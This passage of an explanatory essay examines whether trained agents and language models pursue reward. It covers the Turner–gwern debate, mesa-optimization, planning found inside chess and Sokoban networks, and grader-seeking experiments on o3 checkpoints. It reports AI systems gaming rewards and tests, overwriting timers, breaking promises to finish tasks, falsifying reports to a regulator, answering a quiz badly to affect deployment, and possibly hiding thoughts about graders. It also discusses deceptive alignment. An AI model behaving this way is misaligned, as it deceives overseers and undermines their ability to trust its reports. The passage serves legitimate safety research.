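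Byrnes partly agrees but thinks Turner claims too much. He would say that an agent won't necessarily try to maximize reward. If reward and task completion nearly always occur together in an agent's first experiences, the agent might end up wanting either one, or both to different degrees, and Byrnes thinks it is hard to predict which. If it mostly wants to complete the task, and is by then capable enough to control what it tries, it might deliberately avoid the experiences that would teach it to want reward.

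According to Byrnes, what an agent should do to protect its goals depends on when learning happens. He imagines an agent that wants raspberries to be eaten. If it learns continually from its experiences, as a person does, it should avoid addictive drugs that would make it stop caring about raspberries. If its wish for raspberries is instead in its genes, and those genes spread only if it has many descendants, it should have as many descendants as it can, because they too will eat raspberries.

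A network updated at the end of each attempt is closer to the second case. If the robot cares about trash and understands that a low score will change its parameters, the way to keep caring about trash is to score well, even when that means sweeping trash under the rug. During training it would act as if reward were its goal, even though it was not. Turner's reason for expecting a capable agent to avoid the button would then also be a reason for that agent to seek reward.

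### Policies that can see their rewards

The formula allows reward to be an input to the network, and gwern's main objection relies on this. He argues that Turner's conclusion applies at most to a narrow and largely obsolete class of algorithms. Turner's essay has included a note since 2023 that it addresses the model-free policy-gradient setting, which includes REINFORCE and PPO, a more recent method that builds on the same idea. Model-free methods adjust a policy without learning to predict how the world responds to actions, while model-based methods learn such predictions and plan with them. Gwern argues that humans and language models fall outside that narrow class and do optimize reward.

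He also argues that the conclusion fails even for model-free algorithms, because they can train a network that learns something more sophisticated. In his example, a network with no inputs chooses between two levers and learns by REINFORCE that the left one gives reward. The experimenter then swaps the levers. If the network's weights are frozen, it keeps choosing left forever.

Even with further training, the policy is slow to change. Suppose the policy from the earlier example has drawn A ten times at a reward of 1, so that it now chooses A about 95% of the time. Then the reward for A drops to 0 and the reward for B becomes 1. The update is multiplied by the reward, so drawing A now changes nothing. The policy changes only when it draws B, which takes about 22 draws on average, and after that one update it still chooses A three times in four.

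A network with memory that receives its past rewards as input can behave differently. If the same algorithm trains it on many games in which the levers sometimes swap, it learns to detect the swaps. Suppose the good lever gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%. Each failure on the previously good lever is then four times as likely if the levers have swapped as if they haven't. If the odds of a recent swap start at 1 to 500, they are still only about 1 to 2 after four failures in a row, but about 2 to 1 after five. The best policy switches levers at that point, and the network can do so with its parameters frozen. Training on reward has produced a policy that changes its choice to keep getting rewards when its old habit would fail.

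gwern takes this to show that it is a mistake to infer, from the fact that a learning algorithm does not itself plan, that the policies it produces do not pursue reward. Evolution doesn't plan either, but it produced people who want to win at Go and think ahead about how to do it. His point mirrors Turner's own complaint about the opposite inference, from an algorithm that increases reward to a policy that wants it. If both are right, the algorithm alone does not tell us which kind of policy we will get.

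But it is still unclear what the lever-pulling network pursues. gwern points out that it could be replaced by a one-line rule that stays with the last lever if enough recent choices were rewarded and otherwise switches. Both the network and the rule respond to an input that reports reward, and neither has to be pursuing the number that multiplied the network's updates. Turner's test, which offers a choice between the task and the reward, also cannot be applied because this game has no task apart from the reward. A closer test would give the robot a display of its button presses, train it in homes where owners often change what they reward, and then let it tamper with the display. For a language model working on a program, the results of its own test runs already serve as this display.

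Turner accepts that a system optimizes reward if most of its success comes from an explicit search over actions scored by reward. He and gwern still disagree about whether AlphaZero, a game-playing program that combines search with a learned network, is such a system.

### How much as-if maximization remains

Turner's argument doesn't challenge the process claim, that training tends to increase expected reward. That claim follows almost directly from the policy-gradient formula, since small enough steps along the gradient raise expected reward on average. Exploration matters for the performance claim, that the trained policy scores close to the highest reward possible, because a policy that never tries the best action may score far below what another policy could. The main dispute is about the pursuit claim, that the network has reward as its goal. Turner's argument shows that high reward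 in training is not enough to establish this claim, but not that the claim is false of any particular network.

A policy can still be described as acting as if it maximizes reward, within the limits that the definition already requires us to state. In the game with two actions, a policy that has settled on A acts as if it maximizes reward over the actions it has tried, but its reward is 9 below the maximum over all available actions. Anyone who describes it as a reward maximizer over all its actions will wrongly predict that it picks B. The as-if formula doesn't determine what the robot in the room with the loose button will do, and neither did the training record.

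Turner's argument is also more compatible with as-if descriptions than its title suggests. His test for a reward optimizer depends only on an agent's choices, so it is an as-if test, applied to choices that training did not determine. He and the defenders of reward maximization disagree about what agents would choose in those cases, so an experiment could in principle settle the disagreement.

### When the reward mixes ends with means

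Turner also argues that reward should be understood as a schedule of reinforcement that builds useful habits, not as a measure of how good outcomes are. He points out that engineers already treat it partly this way when they use reward shaping, which means giving extra reward for intermediate steps to speed up learning.

Marklund and colleagues show how bad the outcome can be when a policy does maximize such a reward. Their environment has three states: a common state with a reward of 0, an intermediate state with a reward of −1, and a goal state with a reward of M. An agent that tries to leave the common state succeeds with only a small probability on each step. From the intermediate state, it can stay or move to the goal, and from the goal it returns to the common state. If M is 20 and the chance of leaving the common state is 1%, a full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 19, or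 about 0.19 per step, which is the best possible average.

Suppose the designers reward the intermediate state with 1 instead of −1, since reaching it is progress. The full cycle then earns about 0.21 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 1. A policy that maximizes the designers' reward will stay there forever, with a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible average.

The error can arise without anyone deciding to reward progress. Developers who learn a reward function from people's choices often assume that people compare only the rewards within two short stretches of behaviour, but people also consider what is likely to follow each stretch. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose according to what they expect to follow, and the comparisons cover single steps, the learned reward equals the long-run value of each state plus a constant. In the example, the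 learned reward exceeds that of the common state by about 18.6 in the intermediate state and by only about 19.8 in the goal state. Even if the learned reward is 93% true reward and 7% long-run value, the policy that maximizes it still never leaves the intermediate state.

Some agents have learned to collect reward without completing the intended task. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player's character must climb a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on a reward function learned from human feedback climbed to the top rung and stayed there, because the learned function kept rewarding it for being near the key. In a boat race, another agent drove in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly without finishing the lap. In 1998, researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for moving towards its destination, and it learned to ride in circles.

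These agents are evidence for as-if maximization, because their odd behaviour can be predicted from the reward function but not from the designers' intentions. They easily found the loopholes by ordinary trial and error, whereas Turner thinks an agent is unlikely to find the button by exploring. Their behaviour does not show that they wanted reward, because a habit of staying on the rung would look the same, and none of them had a chance to choose between the rung and the number.

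Engineers can sometimes avoid the problem by rewarding only changes in progress. They assign each state a number, called its potential, and add the change in potential at each step to the reward. If the top rung has a potential of 5 and the floor 0, climbing adds 5, going back down subtracts 5, and waiting on the rung adds nothing. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that this kind of shaping, with an adjustment for discounting, does not change which policies are best. It suits a designer who expects the policy to maximize the reward as written. If Turner is right, the designer should also ask which habits the bonuses will build, since two schemes with the same best policy might build different ones.

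### Turner's revisions and predictions

By 2025, language models were regularly finding illegitimate ways to pass tests, which became widely known as reward hacking, and readers asked Turner whether this had refuted his view. gwern thought it had, and argued that Claude models cheat on tests because they optimize reward. In a December 2025 post, Turner replied that the term covers two different behaviours. In reward optimization, the system tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the function that computes it. In specification gaming, it finds an unintended way to produce output that scores well, such as hardcoding the answers to tests. Turner had denied that training would generally produce reward optimization, and he considers nearly everything seen so far to be specification gaming. Attempts to tamper with the reward have been rare in the experiments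 he cites.

Some cases are hard to classify, such as a model that was asked to make a function run faster and overwrote the timer so that it always returned zero. One reader replied to Turner that this is specification gaming, because the timer is an input to the reward function, like a camera that watches a robot. Other readers doubted that the distinction matters much in practice, since a model that will do anything to pass the tests is a problem whether or not it would also overwrite its reward. One answer was that it matters for defences, because someone who expects a true reward optimizer should worry less about which goal it has and more about securing the reward function against it.

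Turner withdrew one of his 2022 arguments. He had reasoned that reward-seeking could become an agent's main goal only if it took hold early in reinforcement learning, when the agent did not yet know about reward. But a pretrained language model may already have thoughts about reward when reinforcement learning begins, and training could strengthen them.

He now thinks direct reward optimization is more likely than he did in 2022, for two further reasons. Models may have learned from their training text that clever AI systems always chase reward, and may come to act that way themselves. It also now seems easy to deliberately make a model prioritize reward, perhaps just by telling it to. He still predicts that reinforcement learning will not produce a reward optimizer spontaneously, and he set out conditions under which he would be wrong.

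To refute his first prediction, a published result would have to show that a system trained by reinforcement learning, given a clear choice between getting a higher reward signal and completing the task, chooses the signal more than 70% of the time across diverse tasks. The behaviour must come from standard training, without instructions to maximize reward or examples of doing so. The system must also try to influence the reward signal itself, by tampering with it or deceiving whatever assigns it. Finding an unintended way to complete tasks would not be enough.

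The second prediction, about the cause, fails only if the first one fails and there is also evidence that the behaviour does not come from what the model has read about AI. Researchers could get that evidence by repeating the result with a model whose training text never mentioned AI, by reliably removing the stereotype of the misbehaving AI and showing that the behaviour persists, or by credibly tracing the behaviour to reinforcement learning alone.

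These conditions make the predictions testable, but the first is narrower than the claim it is meant to represent. Turner says in the same post that reward optimization includes choosing actions because they maximize reward, even without tampering, and that nobody can reliably test for that motive. A model that always worked out what its grader would reward and did exactly that, but never tampered with the grader, would not falsify his prediction. It might still choose reward over the task whenever the two conflicted, which is the behavior his 2022 definition concerns.

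## Networks that search for high-scoring actions internally

Turner's test for a reward optimizer depends only on an agent's choices, but the procedural reading also requires the system to compute what would increase its training objective. Engineers wrote that computation into a few game-playing programs, but researchers have had to look for signs of it in the internal activity of other networks.

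### One step of AlphaZero's search

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes its two parts. A neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and a value, which estimates the expected result if a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. A search program written by the engineers uses these outputs to look ahead before each move.

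The search builds a tree of possible continuations, one simulation at a time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides a simulation of this kind into four phases. It selects moves down the tree until it reaches a new position, adds that position to the tree, evaluates it with the network, and passes the value back up along the moves that led there. In each position already in the tree, it selects the move a with the highest

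Q(a) + U(a)

Q(a) is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached after move a. U(a) is a bonus for moves to which the network assigns high probability and that the search has rarely tried. A typical bonus is P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a)), where P(a) is the probability the network assigns to a, N(a) is the number of simulations that have tried a, and N is the total of N(a) over all moves.

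Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.8 and move B a probability of 0.2. After 16 simulations, the search has tried A 12 times, with an average value of 0.1, and B 4 times, with an average of 0.3. A scores 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.35 and B scores 0.3 + 0.16 = 0.46, so the next simulation tries B. If it reaches a new position with a value of 0.8 for the player choosing between A and B, B's average rises to 0.4. B then scores 0.54 and A scores 0.35, so the search tries B again.

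During training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for each move and chose moves with probability proportional to how often the search had tried them. If the network gave move B a probability of 0.2 and 700 of the 800 simulations tried B, training would push that probability towards 0.875.

This search meets the requirement for the procedural reading because changing its estimate of a move's result can change the move it picks. In the example, changing the new position's value from 0.8 to −0.8 would lower B's average to 0.08 and its score to 0.22, and the search would go back to A.

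### The network, the search and the rules

The network alone doesn't compare the results of different moves in this way. It represents the expected result and the search program does the comparing, so the procedural reading is established only for the two together. Even together, they maximize the expected reward rather than minimize the loss, which is high when the network's value differs from the actual result or its move probabilities differ from the search's choices. A program that chose moves to lower this loss would steer towards positions whose results are easy to predict, and nothing in AlphaZero's search favours such positions.

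In his dispute with gwern over AlphaZero, Turner argues that searching with an evaluator learned from reward doesn't show that the system pursues the reward signal rather than something that accompanied it in training, such as capturing pieces. gwern replies that a long enough search reaches finished games, which the rules score correctly, so errors in the network's value estimates eventually stop affecting the choice of move.

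How much the search relies on the network's estimates depends on the position. With 30 legal moves per turn, there are about 6 × 10¹⁴ possible sequences of ten moves. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, or 4.8 million in a minute. Near the end of a game, the search can reach many finished games, but in the opening it relies almost entirely on the network's estimates. KataGo's losses to the ring attack show that a search deep enough for superhuman play can still fail to correct errors in those estimates.

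AlphaZero's search gets part of its objective from the rules of the game and the rest from the network's parameters. If engineers reversed the scoring of finished games after training, so that a loss counted as 1 and a win as −1, the search would find and choose ways to lose near the end of a game. In the opening, it would still head for positions that were good under the old scoring, because the network's value estimates would not have changed.

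*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, which is not given the rules and relies entirely on what it has learned. Its network predicts the reward that each imagined action would bring, and the search uses those predictions. If the scoring were reversed, MuZero would keep trying to win by the old rules, even on the last move, until further training changed its predictions. It searches for actions with high predicted reward, which matches actual reward only while the predictions are accurate.

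The researchers also tested MuZero with a single simulation per move, so it simply followed the network's move probabilities. It still played Atari games well, and they suggested that the network had learned to internalize the benefits of search. A good score cannot show whether the network had learned to look ahead or had just learned which moves tend to work in each kind of position.

### Look-ahead inside a chess network

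In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested whether the network in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine similar to AlphaZero, looks ahead. They removed the engine's search and studied the network that proposes moves, a transformer with 109 million parameters that keeps a separate internal representation for each of the 64 squares. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved but a weaker one did not. In one, White puts a knight on g6, a pawn has to capture it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its choice of first move should depend on information about the third.

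The researchers made a slightly altered copy of each position, for example by adding a piece, and ran the network on both. Then they replaced the internal activity for one square in the original run with the activity from the altered run. When they did this in one of the middle layers for the square where the third move would land, the log odds of the correct first move fell by 1.88 on average, equivalent to a fall in probability from 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any unrelated square averaged 0.55.

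They also found a component that often carried information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Setting one of its numbers to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than setting the other 4,095 to zero. A probe predicted the third move from the network's internal activity with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random parameters.

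These interventions changed the network's choice of move, so they are better evidence of look-ahead than the probe alone. But the researchers studied one line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compared several. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that the network considers alternative lines and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How much it looked ahead varied greatly with the position.

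Leela's network is also only a partial example of a network trained without a planner. It runs without one, but its developers trained it to match moves that an earlier network had chosen with the help of search. Looking ahead may help it imitate those moves, so the evidence doesn't show that the network considers the chance of winning and picks the move that increases it.

A later paper, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025), found 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer of the network favoured the correct move but the final output did not. The paper identified the move each layer favoured by applying the network's final output stage to that layer. The look-ahead mechanism still worked, but the last layers replaced the correct move, often a sacrifice, with a safer one. When the researchers shifted the network's internal activity away from safe play, it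 solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

The training objective doesn't explain these mistakes. The researchers ran the training search on the same puzzles, and on average it gave 93.1% of its simulations to the correct move. In 97% of the puzzles, the network estimated a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move it chose. Leela's network therefore contains both look-ahead and an estimate of the result, but its choice of move does not always follow either. The researchers think these positions probably never occurred in training, where a preference for safe moves may usually have worked well.

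### Plans in a box-pushing agent

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a character pushes boxes around walls and onto marked targets. The character cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that learned the game by model-free reinforcement learning, without a built-in planner or a planner's moves to copy. They counted the agent as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and was influenced by them when it acted.

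Researchers trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, which direction the agent would next step onto it from and which direction it would next push a box off it. The predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the agent sometimes dropped a direct route that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before starting, its plans improved during the wait.

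To test whether the agent followed these plans, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short route. They then added the probes' patterns to its internal activity, so that it represented the short route as unused and the long route as its next step. Adding them in the last layer made the agent walk the long way in 98.8% of attempts, compared with 27.8% for random patterns of similar size. When the long route was for a box, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%.

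In earlier work on a similar agent, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) could predict the agent's actions about 50 steps ahead from its internal activity. At the start of a level, the agent sometimes walked in circles, which gave it more computation before it committed to a push. They showed that training encouraged this pacing. An agent that maximized reward would also pace if the extra computation increased its reward by more than the extra steps reduced it.

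In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out part of the mechanism. Some of the network's units represent pushing a box in a particular direction from a particular square, and its weights extend these pushes into routes one square at a time. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity, which travels back along a route and erases its last few steps, so that another route can take over. When two routes conflict, the one with stronger activity suppresses the other. Erasing the stored activity of the 59 sets of units involved lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other sets. Multiplying the weights that extend routes by 1.4 let the agent solve a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards.

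The network performs a search, but the known parts of that search deal with walls, boxes and targets. The researchers did not identify a step that compares routes by how much reward they would bring. The network may still make such a comparison, because the strength of a route's activity might track expected reward indirectly, and the researchers could not interpret 21 of the sets of units. The evidence so far fits a search for routes to targets at least as well as a search for reward.

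The evidence for planning in language models is more scattered. Choosing correctly between "a" and "an" requires information about the noun that follows. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found internal features that represent the planned word and influence the words before it. Larger models planned more, but they learned separate planning abilities for common tasks rather than a general mechanism. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found that in some models a probe could detect a future word, but changing the representation of that word did not change the output. In both studies, the plan concerns a word the model will write. Good planning of this kind lowers the training loss, but it does not require the model to represent the loss.

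### Base objectives and mesa-objectives

Hubinger and colleagues define the base objective as the one that training uses to adjust the network. If the trained network itself runs a search, they call it a mesa-optimizer and the objective of its search the mesa-objective. The engineers specify the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever training happened to produce. Once training stops, the base objective affects the network's actions only through the parameters that training left behind. Making the two objectives match is the inner alignment problem.

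The Sokoban agent's base objective is expected reward. If its planning counts as search under this definition, its mesa-objective could be either reward or getting boxes onto tiles that look like targets. Both would produce the same plans in every training level. The interventions on its plans show that the agent follows them, but they don't show how it ranks them, so they can't distinguish between the two objectives. Bush and colleagues also watched the agent plan in unusual levels, with extra boxes or with walls that appeared and disappeared, but a box on a target was still the right result in all of them. A level where marked tiles no longer earned reward would be more informative, if the agent had some way to find this out.

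An agent can also search for reward as a means to another goal, like the robot that scores well in training to protect its concern for trash. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment. If a researcher found such a network estimating the reward of each action and changed those estimates, the network's behaviour would change. That would satisfy the procedural reading for the situations tested, but the network might stop using the estimates once high reward no longer served its other goal.

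Search may not be the right thing to look for. Hubinger and colleagues assume that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for having one. The chess puzzles in which Leela's network overrides its own look-ahead are a reason to doubt that search is sufficient.

### Search in unfamiliar situations

If a system searches for actions that score highly on its training objective, describing it as maximizing that objective is more likely to be accurate in situations that training did not cover. A trash-collecting robot with fixed habits can do well only where those habits still work. A robot that ranks plans by expected button presses can reach a loose button in a room unlike any it has seen, even if it has to open a door on the way. Chess gives some evidence for this, because the full Leela engine, given enough search,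 found the correct moves on the puzzles that its network got wrong. Checkmate still meant a win in these unusual positions, so looking further ahead could correct the network's mistakes.

The predictions used in the search also have to remain accurate. More search time only slightly improved MuZero's play on Atari games, and the improvement levelled off at around 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that its model of these games may have been less accurate than its model of Go. An agent that aims for reward and searches well can still fail to get it if it wrongly predicts the effects of its actions.

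Internal search can make the as-if description less accurate if its objective differs from the training objective. Suppose a robot ranks plans by how little trash it can see, which in training nearly always matched whether the owner pressed the reward button. One plan in 1,000 hides the trash in a way that the owner will notice and refuse to reward. A robot that considers 10 plans has about a 1% chance of finding such a plan, while a robot that considers 5,000 has about a 99% chance. If hiding trash takes less effort than binning it, the second robot will almost always hide it, so predictions that it will maximize reward will be wrong more often than they would be for the first robot.

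## Experiments on whether language models follow the grader

Researchers who looked inside the Sokoban agent could not tell whether it ranks its routes by reward, and the internals of large language models are harder to interpret. Most experiments on language models therefore examine the models' choices, but good behaviour in training is little evidence of what a model aims for. In the programming tasks from the section on networks with the same loss, for example, a model that aims for the approval of its grader (whatever scores its output) behaves just like one that aims to write the programs users want, as long as the grader approves exactly those programs.

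Training on more tasks may not stop a model from following its grader. In CoinRun, an agent that always ran right lost reward once the coin was elsewhere, so training on such levels could correct it. A model that accurately predicts its grader and acts on the prediction never loses reward in this way. Where the grader makes mistakes, training favours this model over one that does the task as intended.

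*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. This is broader than Turner's test for a reward optimizer, because it allows for degrees and the grader may be an evaluation or monitor not used in training. The boat-race agent that kept hitting the same targets does not count, since it collected reward without any concept of a grader. A model can be reward-seeking on coding tasks but not in ordinary conversation, so each measurement applies only to the kind of task tested.

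### Changing what a model believes

This definition suggests changing only what the model believes about its grader and seeing whether its behaviour changes. The easiest way to do this is through the prompt. In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, the prompt asks for an odd or an even number, and a field next to the request hints that the opposite kind will earn the reward. The experiment used OpenAI's o3 at several points in its training. A checkpoint from late in reinforcement learning followed the hint more often than an early checkpoint or the released model did. The model didn't follow the hint when the field was called something like "cost" or "loss", so it was not simply obeying anything conspicuous. The late checkpoint sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt stated that doing so would be misaligned, or that a human would review its reasoning afterwards.

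But a capable model may recognize such a prompt as a test. Højmark and colleagues saw models conclude that the stated grader preference was a trap and side with the user or the developer instead. One did so because it expected the real graders to reward siding with users. Such a model appears loyal to users even though it is following what it believes the real graders want.

The researchers therefore put the belief into the model's parameters. They had a language model write thousands of documents, including news articles, internal memos and academic papers, as if a particular claim were true. They then fine-tuned the model being tested to predict this text, as in pretraining. Earlier work had found that models treat claims learned this way much like genuine knowledge and apply them to related tasks. The documents described what graders and other parties prefer, but never how AI models respond,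 because the model could then have copied the behaviour described.

Most of the claims concerned choices of Python style that have no right answer. A program can build a list in one compact expression, called a comprehension, or in a loop. It can put text in single or double quotes, and handle errors quietly or stop at once. Little except habit or somebody's preference would therefore lead a model to choose one option over the other.

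An early version of the test failed because it described only one party's preference. The researchers had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then fine-tuned it on documents in which EU law favoured comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership must support EU law, and it wrote comprehensions. Similarly, a model that cares only about users might infer from a grader's preference for comprehensions that users like them too.

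### The grader gap

To prevent this inference, the researchers set the grader against another party. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on documents in which the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If R is the share of a copy's answers that contain a feature f, such as comprehensions, then

grader gap = R(grader prefers f, users prefer the opposite) − R(grader prefers the opposite, users prefer f)

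If the copies use comprehensions in 70% and 30% of their answers, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed users' preferences instead would have a negative gap, and one that wrote comprehensions 95% of the time regardless of what it had read would have a gap of zero. The researchers ran the same comparison with OpenAI's leadership in place of users, and with an invented EU law on code style that they expected to matter little.

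A difference in percentages can understate a change when the feature is already very common or very rare, so the researchers also measured the gap in log-odds, the logarithm of R/(1 − R). On this scale, a rise from 95% to 99% is about as large as a rise from 50% to 84%. A rate of exactly 0 or 1 would make the log-odds infinite, so they estimated each rate as (k + 1)/(n + 2), where k is the number of answers with the feature among n answers. This formula, also used for the coin tosses in the section on low loss, gives a rate of 1/302 for a feature that never appears in 300 answers.

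### Checkpoints of o3

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI applied the test to four checkpoints from the reinforcement learning that gave o3 its capabilities, before any safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style features, six pairs of parties and two directions. On average across 14 coding tests, the grader gap grew from the early checkpoint to the late one, whether the grader's rival was users, the leadership or the EU law. The gaps between pairs that did not include the grader changed comparatively little. Those gaps should also have grown if later checkpoints had merely become more responsive to any preference in the documents.

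The grader's advantage over users clearly grew on short Python problems, but on a test that combined coding with an ethical dilemma, the researchers estimated only a 17% probability that it had grown. They offer several guesses about why the results differed, including that the model may recall the documents less often in some settings.

Quotation marks matter little, so the researchers repeated the experiment to test honesty instead. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and a leadership that insists on honesty, and the other set swapped these preferences. In the test, a model needs a supervisor's permission to continue a coding task, and gets it only by promising not to use a tool that the task requires. The model can then keep its promise and leave the task unfinished, or break it by using the tool.

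| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded task completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The odds of a broken promise were about 68 times as high in one condition as in the other for the late checkpoint, but only about twice as high for the early checkpoint.

The 87% rate of promise-breaking is weak evidence by itself, because the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before reading any of the documents. The 9% rate is more informative. In that condition, the leadership wanted the task finished but the grader favored honesty, and the late checkpoint usually gave up the task. A model that was always honest would have kept its promise in both conditions, and one that always finished the task would have broken it in both.

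The documents described situations much like this one, in which a rule obstructs a task, so the effect might be smaller in less similar situations. But it also appeared in a test where the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator. In that test too, the gap was small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

### Models with known dispositions

Nobody knows what o3 was aiming for, so these results could reflect a flaw in the test. The researchers checked the test on models they had trained to please a particular party. They started from gpt-oss-120b, a model whose parameters OpenAI has published, and gave it tasks with documents containing conflicting demands from users, a grader and the leadership. They told it which party to please, kept the attempts in which it did, and had it rewrite its reasoning as though pleasing that party were its own goal.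 They then fine-tuned a separate copy of the model for each party on that party's attempts.

On short Python problems, the test identified the right party for all three models. For example, when the feature was comprehensions, the model trained to please the grader favoured the grader over users by 81 points. On the three other coding tests, however, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers point out that gpt-oss-120b favoured the grader before this training, and that the training worked least well for the user-pleasing model. These explanations are reasonable, though they came after the result. They also suggest that the size of a single model's gap is hard to interpret, since it may include a lean unrelated to the model's goal. The change between two versions of one model is more reliable, because a constant lean cancels out.

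Højmark and colleagues made two more comparisons of this kind. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had used reinforcement learning to train two models on coding tasks whose tests they could tamper with, and both had learned to do so. Højmark and colleagues measured the versions from before and after this training. On comprehensions, gpt-oss-120b's average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points, while that of Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, rose only from 2 to 15. Redwood already had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had learned to cheat more thoroughly than Kimi K2.5.

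Training on gameable tasks seems to have made the models more responsive to graders in general. A narrow habit of tampering with tests would not explain these increases, because the documents never mentioned the tricks the models had learned and the experiment measured only the style of their code. The effect also appears in a released model, since the 33-point gap was measured on gpt-oss-120b as OpenAI published it.

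### Other explanations for the rise

The late o3 checkpoint might have had a larger gap because it was better at using what it had read. It mentioned the false facts in its reasoning more often than the early checkpoint did, even among answers with similar amounts of reasoning. In the ten tests that place a small coding task inside an ethical conflict, the share of the longest answers that mentioned the false facts rose from about 1% to 11%. But when asked directly, all four checkpoints could recall the false facts about equally well.

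The researchers then looked only at answers whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly. The average gap still grew against all three rivals, with at least 99.7% probability in each case. But on those ten tests, this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers, and on several it kept none, so the comparison depends on a few unusual answers.

Another possibility is that training on many graded tasks made the model more likely to believe that graders care about quotation marks, and less likely to believe that a company's leadership does. The late checkpoint rated the documents slightly less realistic than the early one did, by similar amounts for every party. The researchers regard this as weak evidence, since a model's rating may not match how deeply it absorbed a claim.

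Graders may also be more closely related to programming than users, executives or regulators are, so a model that is better at programming may be more likely to take them into account. A direct test would put the grader in conflict with Python's official style guide, but the researchers have not tried this. The honesty results make this explanation less likely, because keeping a promise is not a matter of coding style, but the honesty test still took place within a coding task.

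The evidence on how the gap grows comes from one training run, and outsiders cannot repeat it because OpenAI hasn't released the checkpoints. Chance is a smaller concern. When the researchers fine-tuned a smaller model five times for the same setting, each time on a different sample of documents, the final rates ranged only from 82% to 86%. The samples shared more than four-fifths of their documents, so independent samples would probably vary more.

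### Reasoning about graders

Models that reason in words before answering sometimes mention graders unprompted. Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya studied this in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment blog. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of the task, by analogy with a tabletop game player who uses knowledge their character would not have.

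Metagaming increased during o3's capabilities training, before any safety training. In tests of alignment, the share of attempts in which the model remarked that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The model never made this remark in tests of engineering ability, but broader reasoning about scoring and oversight also became more common in those tests. Longer reasoning does not fully explain the increase, because metagaming also increased in a test where the length of the model's reasoning stayed about the same.

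Incentives also affected the model's reasoning about being evaluated. In one test, the model learns that a high score on a quiz will prevent its deployment, which gives it a reason to answer badly. Reasoning about being evaluated increased over training in this version, but did not increase significantly in a version where a low score would prevent deployment.

A model can reason about a grader without obeying it. On a survey about seeking power, the model reasoned about oversight increasingly during training, but its rate of misaligned answers ended close to where it began. Written reasoning can also leave out some behavior aimed at the grader. On tests designed to draw out reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that two o3 checkpoints reasoned explicitly about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39–42%.

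Safety training had mixed effects. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared the late checkpoint with the o3 that OpenAI released. On the test with falsified reports, metagaming fell from 54.9% of attempts to 2.7%, and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had learned not to put its thoughts about graders into words. On an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. On the quiz, it rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions from 1.7% to 10.8%.

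Critics of the concept object that what lies "outside the story" of a task depends on what its author had in mind, which a model can only infer from the text. If someone asks a model whether a passage is part of a process for overseeing AI, it can hardly answer without considering who would ask and why, so an experimenter could count ordinary interpretation as metagaming. This objection is strongest for questions about testing and weaker when a model with a programming task speculates about hidden checks that nobody mentioned. Schoen and Nitishinskaya themselves write that metagaming is not harmful in itself, and that the transcripts do not directly reveal why the model took misaligned actions.

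### Grader awareness inside Claude

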